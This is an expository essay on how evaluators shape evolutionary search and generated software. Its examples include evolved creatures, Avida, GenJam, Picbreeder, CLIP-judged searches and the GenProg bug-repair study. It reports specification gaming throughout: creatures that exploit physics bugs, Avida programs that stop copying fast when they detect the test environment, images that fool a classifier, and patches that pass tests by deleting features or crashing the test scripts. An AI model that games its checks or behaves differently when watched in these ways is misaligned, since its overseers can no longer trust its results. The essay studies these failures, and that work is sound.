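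Marc Lanctot was watching with colleagues at DeepMind's London office. He recalls that the colleague commenting on the game, a knowledgeable player who also understood how AlphaGo worked, was taken aback and stopped talking for a moment. The group spent the next hour or two trying to work out what the plan might be.

If DeepMind had instead hired professionals to mark every move, and trained AlphaGo to get high marks, they would probably have given Move 37 a low mark, and training would have made such moves rarer. They would also have given high marks to the joseki, the standard corner sequences that players have refined over centuries. According to Silver, AlphaGo Zero found the human joseki for itself during 40 days of training, and later dropped some of them in favour of its own. Top players now study the new sequences. Training on the professionals' marks alone would have done little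 to move the system away from the old ones.

Poker is a similar case, with money as the score. Libratus, a program that beat top professionals in 2017, sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot of only $100 or $200. Noam Brown, who led the team behind it, explains in the collection by Dharna and colleagues that strong players had avoided such bets because they associated them with bad players, who bet everything for no good reason. This was a sensible rule for judging people, but it was wrong about Libratus, which made such bets with the right mix of hands. Professionals have since copied it.

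These stories show that human understanding can make an evaluator worse when the rules already define success completely. In that case, an expert's opinion of a move is a proxy, because it is a guess about whether the move helps to win. People tell these stories because the experts turned out to be wrong, so the stories don't show how often an expert's doubts about a machine's move are justified.

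### Creatures that fell over

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with simple neural networks driving their joints. He wanted them to travel over land, so he scored each one by its average ground speed during ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would evolve limbs or move like snakes. Lehman and colleagues recount that at first he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of which added a somersault to travel further.

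A tall body can score well by falling over. If a uniform pole ten metres high topples without slipping, its middle ends up five metres to one side, which is an average of half a metre a second over ten seconds. A pole twice as high scores twice as much. Mutations can easily make a body taller, but walking is harder to evolve because several joints must push at the right times, and a creature that gets the timing slightly wrong may go nowhere.

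Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before the scoring began, so that falling from its starting position earned nothing. His swimming creatures then exploited errors in the simulated physics by twitching small body parts very fast. Some jumpers knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a bug that threw them into the air. After he corrected these faults too, the creatures evolved many real ways of moving around.

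Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most of the results were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres. But some runs produced a tall tower that scored well while standing still, because its centre of gravity was already high. So he changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that started lowest. Some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times as well. When he watched them, he saw a heavy head on a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air without jumping.

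From the scores alone, the runs would have looked like a great success, but anyone who saw the creatures could tell that they weren't jumping. The evaluator in these experiments never had to recognise a jump. Human understanding came in only after each run, when someone watched the results and changed the rule.

This doesn't always work well. Some physicists wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and a computer scientist, William Punch, set up an evolutionary search that used their energy model as the score. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected the model, but gave up the collaboration when the next results violated another physical law. Lehman and colleagues conclude that fitness functions often leave out what experts know but don't state, because the experts never thought anyone would propose a solution that violates it.

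### Why the same kind of rule works for Go

A Go result and a creature's speed are both simple to compute, and neither requires understanding. They differ in how closely they match what people want. Someone who builds a Go program wants it to win, and the rules define winning, so a strange move that leads to more wins is a good move, however long the search that found it. Sims wanted creatures that walked, and speed over the ground was only a proxy for that. Dharna and colleagues make the same distinction and warn that the creativity behind Move 37 can become reward hacking when the goal is only a rough proxy.

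Even winning can become a mere proxy for playing well if a program can win by means outside the game. In 1997, students at the University of Texas wrote programs to play five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One entry used an evolved neural network that could choose squares extremely far away, and it won many games by doing so immediately. The opposing programs enlarged their stored board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. The students presumably wanted a program that was good at the game, but the score also included wins over crashed opponents. AlphaGo could not win this way because it could only choose among the 361 points of a fixed board.

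Charles Ofria wanted to stop programs in Avida from evolving to copy themselves faster. He measured every new mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and eliminated the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level for a while, then began to rise again. The test environment always used the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when those inputs appeared, while still copying fast in the main environment.

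Ofria gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. Programs then evolved that performed their speed-raising tasks only some of the time. One that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and its offspring could copy quickly afterwards. He solved the problem by tracking how fast programs copied in the main environment and removing any that copied faster than their ancestors. The new rule needed no more understanding than the old one. It worked better because it measured copying speed in the main environment instead of relying on a sample of behaviour from a separate test.

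### What blind selection costs

Natural selection also measured reproduction where it happened, in the real world, and the world did the measuring for free. Anyone who wanted to repeat the process on a computer would have to pay for it. The estimate that Yampolskiy quotes, 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ calculations a second, comes from Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, who built it up like this:

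1. There are about 10¹⁹ insects in the world. If each has 10⁵ neurons, as a fruit fly does, that makes 10²⁴ neurons.
2. Birds, mammals, reptiles, small crustaceans and the rest might raise this to 10²⁵.
3. Simulating one neuron takes about 1,000 calculations a second with a very simple model, and about 1.2 million with a realistic one. More detailed models could take 10,000 times as many again, while more abstract ones could manage with a hundredth or a thousandth of the simple model's figure.
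4. Nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years. To simulate a billion years in one year, the computer has to run 10⁹ times faster than life.

These steps produce the top of the range but not the bottom. For the top, 10²⁵ neurons times about 10¹⁰ calculations for the most detailed model times 10⁹ is 10⁴⁴. With one calculation per neuron per second, the product is 10³⁴, a thousand times the printed 10³¹. The higher figure also fits better with their remark that a century of progress would not close the gap. They assume a tenfold gain every 6.7 years, which over a century would take the fastest computer of 2012 from 10¹⁶ almost to 10³¹.

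Yampolskiy quotes another estimate, based on the copying and use of DNA rather than on neurons, that the evolution of humans took about 10⁵⁰ operations. Performing them in one year would require roughly 3 × 10⁴² operations a second, which also falls inside the range.

Nearly all of the neurons in the estimate belong to insects and other animals. Before farming there were fewer than ten million people, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons between them, less than one ten-millionth of the total. This is partly why selection by survival is so inefficient. It could not concentrate on the lineages that were becoming intelligent, and much of it drove unrelated changes, such as those in parasites and the immune systems that fight them. Evolution also kept producing mutations that had always been lethal.

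An engineer who understood what intelligence is could avoid much of this computation. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a series of intelligence tests that get gradually harder, which would help brains evolve as the smaller rewards helped EQU evolve. They also think a good test might need far less computation than simulating an animal's whole life. They can't say how much computation this would save, and mention 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude as possibilities. Taking 25 orders of magnitude off 10³⁴ leaves 10⁹, which is less than a phone can do, so we can't tell from the estimate whether evolving a mind on a computer is practical. Natural selection produced intelligence without understanding it, but the search may have been many billions of times longer as a result.

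The estimate also covers only one planet on which evolution succeeded. Shulman and Bostrom point out that any intelligent species will find that evolution produced it, however unlikely that was. Intelligence may eventually evolve on most planets with life, or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. We can't tell which from our existence alone, though Shulman and Bostrom think that details of the evolutionary record give some further evidence. So we know from human beings that an evaluator without understanding *can* produce something very complex, but not whether it would do so again.

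### Aims that nobody selected

Natural selection scored animals on reproduction, but people do not generally aim to have as many descendants as possible. They use contraception, adopt other people's children and join celibate religious orders. Evolution gave people many particular wants, for food, sex, company, status and the safety of their children. For most of the past, people who acted on these wants tended to leave descendants. Dennett also counts art, science and morality among human purposes, and thinks evolution can explain how creatures came to have them.

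This is no failure from a human point of view, but it would be one for a designer who ran the whole process to get creatures devoted to reproduction and checked only how many offspring each one had. The results would have looked excellent for hundreds of thousands of years, until the creatures invented the contraceptive pill. The designer could not have foreseen this from the count, because before then a creature that wanted sex and loved its children would have had about as many offspring as one that wanted descendants.

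## Evolved music and pictures judged by people, rules and neural networks

Music has nothing like the rules of Go, so people who wanted to evolve jazz solos needed another kind of evaluator. In the 1990s and early 2000s they tried single listeners, audiences, textbook rules, neural networks, and finally no evaluator at all. Most of this happened within two projects, each of which changed the evaluator but kept the same general task. The evidence is mostly the builders' own judgments of what they heard, but it is the closest we have to a controlled comparison.

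### GenJam and its mentor

John Biles, a trumpet player who taught information technology at the Rochester Institute of Technology, introduced GenJam (short for Genetic Jammer) in 1994. Biles explains in *Life with GenJam* (1999) that the program breeds a soloist rather than a single solo. The soloist consists of 64 measures and 48 phrases, and each phrase is a list of four measures to play in order. A measure has eight slots, each an eighth note long, which hold numbers from 0 to 15. A 0 is a rest and a 15 holds the previous note. The numbers from 1 to 14 start a new note, which GenJam takes from a scale that fits the current chord.

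Here is one of Biles's phrases with the four measures it calls for:

```
phrase 35    fitness 25    measures 23, 14, 59, 8

measure 23   fitness  7    14 14 13 14 13 12 12 11
measure 14   fitness 26    11 11 10 11 15 12 13 14
measure 59   fitness -9    15  0 12 11 10  9 15  0
measure  8   fitness 18     7  8  9 10 11  9  8  7
```

Measure 59 holds the previous note for one slot, rests, steps down through four notes, holds the last and rests again. Its fitness is −9, but a phrase containing it has a fitness of 25. This can happen because several phrases can share a measure, which may sound worse in some than in others.

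A human mentor supplies the fitness by listening to GenJam improvise and typing g for good, b for bad, or nothing. Each g adds one point to the measure and the phrase that are playing, and each b subtracts one. People take a moment to react, so GenJam delays the window for a measure by two beats. Biles worked out the length of this delay by hiding quotations from familiar tunes among random measures and asking mentors to type g when they recognised one.

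GenJam breeds measures by drawing four at random and replacing the two lowest scorers with children of the other two. It breeds phrases the same way. Its mutations, which are much less blind than Weasel's, may play a measure backwards, turn it upside down, move it along the scale or sort its notes into order. Biles (2000) says in *GenJam in Perspective* that these mutations contain most of GenJam's knowledge of how to develop a melody.

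They have to be good because the mentor is slow. A person can look at twenty pictures at once but has to hear tunes one at a time and at full length. Playing all 48 phrases once takes 768 beats, or nearly five minutes at 160 beats a minute, and a faster computer doesn't shorten this. Biles called this problem the fitness bottleneck. Most of the jazz the mentor hears early on is also bad, and listening to it closely is tiring.

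### What the mentor had to know

Biles used to set up a booth at an annual student technology fair and let passers-by train a soloist. The people most comfortable doing this liked jazz, played music or worked with computers. Those who did none of these things seldom lasted more than one tune, if he could persuade them to start. Although typing g for good or b for bad takes no skill, Biles thinks they knew too little about music to form an opinion and felt intimidated at having to give one.

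Professional music teachers had trouble too, because they were used to giving opinions after a performance, not every few seconds during it. Computer people tended to invent complicated theories of how GenJam "really" worked.

Some mentors tapped on every beat, some tapped rapidly and out of time, and others typed one letter every few measures, yet nearly all reported that the music got better. Biles took this as a sign that evolutionary search copes well with noisy scores. But they would also have reported this if the music improved whatever they typed. One musician at the fair liked what he was hearing but wasn't convinced that he was responsible for it.

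Biles also trained soloists with no marks, so GenJam picked parents at random. In 1994, these soloists sounded little better after dozens of generations than at the start. In 1999, with better mutations and better starting measures, they sounded good but still lacked the "really nice moments" of a well-trained soloist. He also had mentors train several soloists to sound bad, and these got steadily worse, so the marks did have an effect.

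These tests were informal, and Biles knew which soloist he was hearing. If he judged correctly, the musical knowledge he had programmed into GenJam was enough for competent jazz by 1999, but anything better required the mentor.

### A room full of mentors

If a single listener is a bottleneck, an audience can judge the music instead. *GenJam Populi* (Biles and Eign, 1995) describes giving each audience member a card that was green on one side and red on the other. People held up green when they liked the music and red when they didn't, and hid the card if they had no strong feeling. Biles typed g or b at the computer according to the colours he could see. At a concert in Hartford, Connecticut, in November 1994, the audience trained a small soloist for three solos, and Biles then played a fourth tune with it. Biles and Eign later built boxes with two buttons so that listeners could send their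 ratings straight to the computer.

They call it a "naive assumption" that more mentors would speed things up and make the scores more reliable. A hundred people in one room still hear one measure at a time, so they produce more marks for each measure but don't get through the measures any faster. Averaging those marks reduces the effect of slips of the finger, but it also removes strong tastes, since a measure that half the room loves and half hates ends up near zero.

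The crowd did help with shyness. Biles found that people who wouldn't train GenJam alone would usually hold up a card in a group, perhaps because a wrong answer mattered less. (After the training, audiences also used the cards to mark Biles's own first solo. He got mostly green.)

Other people tried to gauge an audience's reactions without asking for ratings. *Evolutionary Music*, a set of tutorial slides (Biles, 2004), mentions an installation called Sound Gallery, where visitors raised a sound's fitness by standing near its loudspeaker. This takes no effort from the visitors, but it is an imperfect proxy because they may stand there for reasons unrelated to the sound, such as drinks being served nearby.

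### A network trained on the mentors' marks

A neural network that had learned a mentor's taste could score thousands of measures without a listener's fatigue. In *Neural network fitness functions for a musical IGA*, Biles, Anderson and Loggi (1996) trained one on musical ideas from populations that human mentors had already marked. The approach failed, and Biles's list of GenJam papers still describes the work as "failed attempts".

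In his 2004 slides, Biles lists general reasons why such networks seldom work as judges of music: they rarely generalise beyond their training examples, the features they measure don't capture the essence of the music, and they ignore its context.

GenJam illustrates how these problems could arise. A trained soloist provides only 64 marked measures, while the format allows more than four billion. A program can count the notes in a measure or add up its leaps, but many dull measures have the same totals as good ones. The mentor disliked measure 59 when hearing it with the whole band, but a network that receives only the measure's eight numbers has no information about the phrases it appeared in or the chords it was played over.

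Simpler music didn't solve the problem. In *GP-Music*, Johanson and Poli (1998) evolved short melodies and trained a network to judge them in place of the user. All the notes had the same length, so there was no real rhythm to judge. Biles's strongest praise for the networks is that one version "worked less badly", and he adds that even toy domains are tricky.

A later attempt went better. *Using Recurrent Neural Networks to Judge Fitness in Musical Genetic Algorithms* (2017) returned to a system based on the 1994 GenJam but used recurrent networks, which process a melody in sequence and retain some information about earlier notes. It reports that the networks could effectively play the role of human feedback but still had problems in many areas. Processing a melody in sequence addresses part of the context problem, but it doesn't account for what the rest of the band is playing.

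### GenJam without fitness

Biles eventually removed the evaluator from GenJam. The first version without a mentor dates from 2001. Biles (2002) says in *GenJam in Transition* that GenJam no longer needs any explicit fitness, which arguably means it is no longer evolutionary computation.

GenJam already worked this way when it traded fours with Biles, a jazz custom in which soloists take turns playing four measures each. A device converts Biles's notes into GenJam's number format, and GenJam mutates them and plays the result a moment later, so nobody has time to reject a bad one. Biles says that GenJam will play well if the human does, and will at least sound competent if the human plays badly.

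Full solos were harder, because there was no human phrase to start from. Random starting measures gave ideas that Biles calls competent but seldom compelling. So he translated short phrases from the book *1001 Jazz Licks* into GenJam's format by hand. GenJam now starts a soloist by choosing 16 of these four-measure licks, which fill all 64 places for measures. The licks are also the first 16 phrases, and the other 32 phrases are crosses between them. Biles concludes that if the generators are good, there is no need to test.

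GenJam still depends on human musical judgement, but people exercised it earlier. Jazz musicians invented the licks, and someone judged them good enough to print. Biles decided which mutations make musical sense and which scale goes with each chord, and he plays the phrases that GenJam answers. He also discards soloists when he gets bored with them.

His choice of format leaves less for an evaluator to judge. GenJam can't play a note that is theoretically wrong for the chord, so nobody needs to penalise wrong notes. But it also can't break the rules on purpose, as great improvisers do. Similarly, a Go program restricted to textbook moves would be safe but would never have played Move 37.

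Removing the evaluator from GenJam also removes the danger that evolution will exploit it. GenJam makes a few changes to good material and stops, so it doesn't run a long search that could find bars of music that score well for the wrong reason. Biles wonders whether any search is left and suggests that GenJam has become "just a fancy melodic transducer".

The composer Rodney Waschka's program GenDash starts with existing music and picks parents at random, and the audience hears every child. For the arias of his one-act opera *Sappho's Breath* (2001), it began with 26 measures and ran for about five generations. Waschka applies his taste by adjusting the program for each piece instead of scoring the tunes.

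### Rules from a textbook

Spector and Alpern (1995) wanted to make the critic replaceable. In the scheme they present in *Induction and Recapitulation of Deep Musical Structure*, a user supplies a critic and a collection of admired works, and evolutionary search produces an artist that satisfies the critic. Their artists were small programs for trading fours, in which a program received a four-measure melody (the call) and had to produce a four-measure response.

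Their critic of 1994 scored responses on five points taken from a jazz teaching book:

- tonal novelty balance
- rhythmic novelty balance
- tonal response balance
- skip balance
- rhythmic coherence

Most of these are balances, presumably because a response with no new notes is dull and one with only new notes has little to do with the call. The programs could use 13 operations on melodies, such as repeating, reversing, inverting or stretching them.

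This critic avoids the delay of having a person listen to every response. A run had 250 programs, up to 21 generations and five test calls for each program, so the critic might have to score about 26,000 responses. At 120 beats a minute, just listening to them would take a person about 58 hours.

The best program in the first generation took a fragment of the call and a stretched copy of it. The best program of the run was much longer, with three layers of transposition and a passage that reversed a melody twice in a row, which presumably changed nothing. The critic scored only the output, as did the evaluator of Becker and Gottschlich's program, which printed "hi" but also contained junk.

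The evolved players did better with the critic than with people. According to an entry in William Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming, the high-fitness music in both 1994 and 1995 "does not appeal artistically to the author", presumably Spector. The rules describe what good responses tend to have in common. A listener can use them to explain a good response after hearing it, but plenty of bad responses follow them too. Biles makes much the same complaint in his slides, where he says theory should be used to explain why something sounds good, not to decide whether it does.

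In 1998, George Papadopoulos and Geraint Wiggins evolved blues choruses and scored them by a fixed weighted sum of eight features, hoping to eliminate subjectivity. According to Biles, the best-sounding result was one that a human had edited.

Rules work better for some musical tasks. Students of harmony learn to write four vocal parts under a melody by following standard rules about what to avoid, and a program can count how many of these a candidate breaks. Biles says this is easy when the chords are given and harder when the program also has to choose them. Even with such rules, evolutionary search may not be the best method, since a conventional rule-based program did better in one comparison. When people can state the rules this well, they can often use them to construct the answer directly.

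### A network trained on Charlie Parker

In 1995 Spector and Alpern replaced the rules with a neural network trained to judge responses. According to Spector's project page, it learned from a small set of melodies by the saxophonist Charlie Parker. Spector and Alpern also shortened the task from four measures to one and gave the programs more general operations, so the two experiments differ in more than the critic.

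Their slides show what one evolved program played in reply to the first measure of Parker's "Billie's Bounce". Parker's measure has eight notes, and the response packs about thirty into the same space.

The network had learned from only a few melodies that Parker played, which would not have taught it how to score a measure of thirty notes. A plausible explanation is that its score for such a measure was close to arbitrary, and the search could exploit that. A person who had never heard of Parker could have rejected the response immediately.

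Spector and Alpern then tried a hybrid critic that combined the rules and the network. The program that evolved under it responded to "Billie's Bounce" with about six notes and to the opening of "My Little Suede Shoes" with about eight. Biles reports that the hybrid worked best of the three. The rules exclude some of the nonsense that the network overrates, and the network captures some of Parker's style that the rules leave out. Neither understands jazz, but a bad program can score well only if its output exploits flaws in both at once.

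Many others used networks as critics of evolved music. *AI Methods in Algorithmic Composition* (2014), a survey, lists examples from 1991 to 2007.

### Biomorphs and the lost insects

The fitness bottleneck is less severe for pictures, because a person can compare a whole screen of them at a glance. Dawkins's biomorphs, the branching figures from *The Blind Watchmaker*, have nine genes that control traits such as the angle of the branches and how many times they divide. A child differs from its parent by one step up or down in one gene, so there are 18 possible children. The user picks whichever one they like.

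Dawkins expected variations on trees, since the drawing rule branches like a tree, but he ended up breeding insect shapes. He didn't record the genes of the first ones, and breeding them again took him a long search, even though he had written the program and knew exactly what he was looking for.

In 2007, Jimmy Secretan, Kenneth Stanley and colleagues at the University of Central Florida opened Picbreeder, a website that made this kind of breeding a shared activity. Each picture comes from a small network that calculates the brightness of every point from its position. A user sees a grid of pictures, selects the ones worth keeping and gets a new grid of their offspring. Users can also publish a picture for others to continue breeding from. This spreads the tedious work of selection over many people, each of whom stops when they get bored.

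Most users had no particular picture in mind. Stanley has often said that he began with an alien face that someone else had bred. In one of its descendants the eyes had moved down and looked to him like wheels, so he went on to breed a car. If he had set out to breed a car and scored every picture by its resemblance to one, he would have had no reason to start with the face. He could use it because he understood the pictures well enough to reinterpret them.

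### Looking for a picture on purpose

In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (2011), Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley tested whether an automatic search could find pictures that Picbreeder users had bred when each picture was set as the target. The search evolved the same kind of picture-drawing network as Picbreeder and scored each candidate by its similarity to the target.

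The search usually failed to reproduce the more complicated pictures, even after tens of thousands of generations, which is more than any Picbreeder user could have sat through. When it came close, its networks tended to be larger and more tangled than the original networks.

Like Weasel's evaluator, this one contained the complete answer. But a picture's ancestors, unlike those of Weasel's phrase, may look nothing like it, as with the alien face and the car. An evaluator that scores pictures by their similarity to the target gives such ancestors low scores, and the search discards them.

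The comparison is a bit unfair to the automatic search, which had to find one particular picture. Picbreeder's famous pictures are the ones that users happened to find and like among a huge number of possible pictures. If Woolley and Stanley had asked users to breed a particular skull from scratch, most would probably have failed too, as Dawkins did for a long time with his insects. So the experiment is strong evidence that similarity is a poor guide to a distant target, but not that human judges are good at reaching one.

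### Rewarding whatever is new

Joel Lehman and Stanley drew a radical conclusion from Picbreeder and dropped the target. Their method, novelty search (2008), gives a candidate a high score for behaving differently from the others. The score is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours among the current candidates and an archive of past ones:

novelty(x) = (1/k) × [d(x, n₁) + d(x, n₂) + … + d(x, nₖ)]

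Here n₁ to nₖ are the neighbours and d is the distance between two behaviours. A candidate that behaves as many others have has close neighbours and scores near zero.

In one experiment they evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a maze full of dead ends. When they scored robots by closeness to the exit, the robots crowded into a dead end near the exit on the map, and only 3 of 40 runs solved the maze. Novelty search scored each robot by how far it stopped from where other robots had stopped. Once many robots had stopped in a dead end, stopping there scored poorly, so the search moved on. It solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs without measuring the distance to the exit.

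This evaluator has even less knowledge built into it than Weasel's, but Lehman and Stanley made the important choice to describe a robot's behaviour by its final position, which is sensible for a maze. The walls helped too. When Lehman and Stanley opened the maze to the outside, robots could keep reaching new positions forever by wandering further away, and novelty search lost nearly all its advantage.

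Choosing the difference measure d is much harder for pictures. If d counts the points at which two pictures differ, every screen of random static is very different from every other, and a search for novelty can produce static indefinitely. A person soon gets bored of static. Picbreeder's users judged which differences were interesting, and nobody has a formula for that judgment.

### Asking a model what is interesting

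Recent systems take this sense from foundation models, large networks trained on human-made text or pictures. In *OMNI* (2023), short for open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness, Jenny Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Jeff Clune used such a model to help choose training tasks for a game-playing agent. An automatic measure of learning progress can exclude tasks that are too hard or already mastered, but it can't exclude pointless ones, so an agent could spend months learning to collect two pieces of wood, then three, then four.

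OMNI also gives a language model a list of the tasks the agent can already do well and asks which of the others would be interesting to learn next. In Crafter, a simple game of gathering materials and making tools, the researchers added many repetitive and impossible tasks to the useful ones. Agents trained on OMNI's choices did better than agents trained on random tasks or on learning progress alone. The researchers had designed the repetitive tasks to be boring, though, so judging them as the researchers did was easier than seeing what is promising in a picture of an alien face.

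The automated search for artificial life, or ASAL, applies a similar idea to pictures. Akarsh Kumar and colleagues, who again included Stanley, described it in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024). Their judge was CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, which converts a picture into a list of numbers so that pictures with similar content get similar lists. They put three different questions to it:

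| What the researchers wanted | What CLIP measured |
| --- | --- |
| a simulation that looks like a given description | how well its pictures match the words |
| a simulation that keeps producing new things | how much each picture differs from all the earlier ones |
| a varied collection of simulations | how much each simulation differs from its nearest neighbour |

One test involved relatives of the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many of their eight neighbours are alive. A rule sets the next state of a live or dead cell for each number of live neighbours from 0 to 8. That makes 18 yes-or-no choices and 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible rules, few enough to try them all. Some rules produced patterns that kept changing in more varied ways than those in the Game of Life, as measured with CLIP. The researchers also found unfamiliar patterns in other simulated worlds.

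These scores come much closer to human judgement than counting different points does. They no longer treat each screen of static as new, because CLIP gives different screens of static roughly the same numbers. But "more varied" here means more varied by CLIP's measure, and people still had to look at the results to say whether they were interesting. The searches also had limited room to find something that CLIP badly overrates, because they used 262,144 candidates and a fixed type of rule.

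### Pictures that fooled the judge

Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Clune showed in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015) that a freer search can thoroughly exploit a network trained to judge pictures. They evolved pictures with the kind of drawing network that Picbreeder uses, but replaced Picbreeder's users with a network trained to recognise a thousand kinds of object in photographs. A picture's fitness was the trained network's confidence that the picture showed a particular kind of object, such as a school bus.

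For half of the object types, the network's confidence in the best picture was above 88%. To a person, most of the pictures were abstract patterns, so the search had mostly found ways to raise the score without producing recognisable objects. The "school bus" consisted of yellow and black stripes, which help to distinguish a photograph of a school bus from one of a lion, but the picture didn't need wheels or windows to score well.

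Nguyen and colleagues then added the evolved pictures to the network's training data, labelled as fakes, and ran the search again. This helped with a network that recognised photographs, where typical confidence fell from 88% to about 12%, but not with a smaller one that recognised handwritten digits. For the smaller network, the search found new meaningless pictures that the retrained version classified as digits with 99.99% confidence.

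They also chose some of the abstract pictures and entered them in a juried student art exhibition at the University of Wyoming, which accepted little more than a third of its submissions. The human judges accepted them and gave them an award.

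## Evolved and generated software judged by tests

Software looks easier to judge than jazz because a computer can run a program and compare its output with the right answer, but somebody has to know that answer first.

### The oracle problem

In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether an output is correct. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of the subject, uses the example of a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. If the function returns false for 1900, it is correct, because years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. A tester who thinks that every fourth year is a leap year would report this answer as a bug. The same tester might try 2000, 2023 and 2024, and a faulty function that only checks whether the year is divisible by four would pass all three tests.

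The oracle problem is the difficulty of getting a machine to tell right outputs from wrong ones. A detailed specification would solve it, but *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) points out that developers often don't have one, so they write test cases by hand. Even this is hard for some programs. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) mentions compilers, simulators and search engines, whose output is so complex that there may be no usable oracle. For example, nobody has a list of the correct results for every search. *The proposal of a novel software testing framework* (2014) claims that a perfect oracle would be as difficult to develop as the original software. Yampolskiy says something similar about the fitness function for an operating system.

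Testers can find some bugs without knowing the right answer. In differential testing, they run two programs that should do the same job and look for disagreements. In metamorphic testing, they check how outputs should relate to each other. For example, the pattern of leap years repeats every 400 years, so a leap-year function should give the same answer for 1900 and 2300. However, a function that always returns false would also pass this test.

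Each of these tests is a small rule that a machine can check, written by a person who understood something about the program. A test suite covers only part of what people want from the program.

### Breeding bug fixes

*GenProg* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that uses evolutionary search to fix bugs. The system starts with a faulty program and a set of tests. The program fails one test because of the bug. The other tests cover what the program already does correctly and should keep doing.

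GenProg makes 40 altered copies of the program and breeds them for up to ten generations. A mutation can delete a statement, insert a copy of a statement from elsewhere in the same program, or swap two statements. Most changes fall on statements that run during the failing test. GenProg can't write new code, but its designers assumed that a programmer who forgot a check in one place had probably included it in another.

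The fitness function counts the tests that a copy passes, with extra weight for the one that triggers the bug:

fitness = 1 × (ordinary tests passed) + 10 × (bug tests passed)

One of the faulty programs was a small web server, which an attacker could crash by sending a message whose stated length was negative. Suppose there are six ordinary tests worth one point each, plus a test worth 10 points that sends the attack and checks whether the server is still running. The faulty server scores 6 and a proper fix scores 16. A server that ignores all requests survives the attack and scores 10, so the search would rank it above the original. Le Goues and colleagues use such a server to explain why GenProg needs the ordinary tests. In their experiment, they also made the attack test request the home page after the attack. GenProg found a good fix, which sent incoming messages through another part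 of the program that already checked their length.

GenProg also fixed the bug that froze Microsoft's Zune music players on 31 December 2008, the 366th day of a leap year, when the code that calculated the date looped forever. On 16 programs, GenProg found a patch that passed the tests in 77% of its trials, taking about six minutes on average.

A later, larger trial covered 105 bugs in eight open-source programs with 5.1 million lines of code. GenProg repaired 55 of them at an average cost of $7.32, according to SIGEVO's *Bronze Award, 2012 Humies, Scalable Human-Competitive Software Repair* (2014). The work won a bronze medal in a competition for evolved results that rival human ones.

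### What the fixes actually did

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, went back to the patches from that trial and checked them. GenProg had produced several patches for many of the bugs:

| | Patches | Bugs with at least one such patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported as repairs | 414 | 55 |
| Gave the right output on every test | 110 | 18 |
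| Correct | 5 | 2 |

Most of the patches had never really passed their tests. For libtiff, an image-handling library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, and did not examine the image it produced. The test scripts for the programming language PHP were themselves PHP programs, and GenProg ran them on the patched copy of PHP, so the software being tested was also running the tests. A patch could break PHP so badly that the test script crashed before it reported a failure, and GenProg counted the crash as a pass.

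The other 110 patches did pass, but 104 of them had the same effect as deleting a piece of the program or making it stop early. A four-line function for a cash machine shows how this can happen:

```
def withdraw(balance, amount):
    if amount >= balance:
        return "refused"
    return balance - amount
```

The bug is in the second line. A customer with £50 should be able to take out all £50, but the function refuses, because the programmer wrote "greater than or equal to" instead of "greater than". Suppose the test suite contains only the first two rows of this table:

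| Withdrawal | Right answer | Original function | With the second and third lines deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £30 from £100 | £70 left | £70 left | £70 left |
| £50 from £50 | £0 left | refused | £0 left |
| £80 from £50 (not in the suite) | refused | refused | −£30 left |

Deleting the check passes both tests but lets customers withdraw money they don't have. GenProg would probably find this patch before the right one, because it moves and deletes whole statements and can't change a comparison inside one. It could make the right fix only if a suitable statement already existed elsewhere in the program.

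In several of the real bugs, a check fired when it shouldn't. The suite had a test for that, but no test required the check to fire when it should. One libtiff patch removed a check on the size of a number, which reopened a security hole that a remote attacker could use to run their own code. Other patches removed whole features, such as the ability to decompress ordinary files.

Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that only removes functionality. It found patches that passed the tests for 27 of the 105 bugs, and correct patches for 3. GenProg, which evolves its patches, did no better, with passing patches for 18 bugs and correct patches for 2.

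Two of the team, Fan Long and Martin Rinard, were also working on competing repair systems, so they had some reason to judge GenProg harshly. But for each wrong patch they analysed, the team wrote a test that exposed the fault, which is much stronger evidence than an opinion. They also found that 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes to what a program did rather than faults, so GenProg had a harder job than the benchmark suggested.

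Programmers had already worked with some of these patches in an earlier experiment on how easy patched code was to understand. They did maintenance tasks on the code, and GenProg's patches took less effort to maintain than human ones, which is less surprising if most of GenProg's were deletions. The programmers could presumably have recognised a missing feature, but Qi and colleagues found no indication of whether any of them thought the patches were wrong.

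### Better tests and no patches

Better tests did not lead GenProg to correct patches for the bugs it had failed to fix. Qi and colleagues repaired the faulty scripts, added a test to expose each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again on those bugs. It produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. When they added tests for those patches too and reran it, GenProg produced no patches.

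Restarting the search with new tests was one alternative to an evaluator with human-level understanding. It rejected bad patches in only two rounds but didn't produce any good ones.

One reason may be that there were hardly any correct patches to find. A later system searched a wider range of changes, which included correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could have reached only 3 of those. The scoring also gave little guidance. For most of the bugs, the original program failed only one test, so there was no score between its own and that of a complete fix, as in the all-or-nothing version of Weasel.

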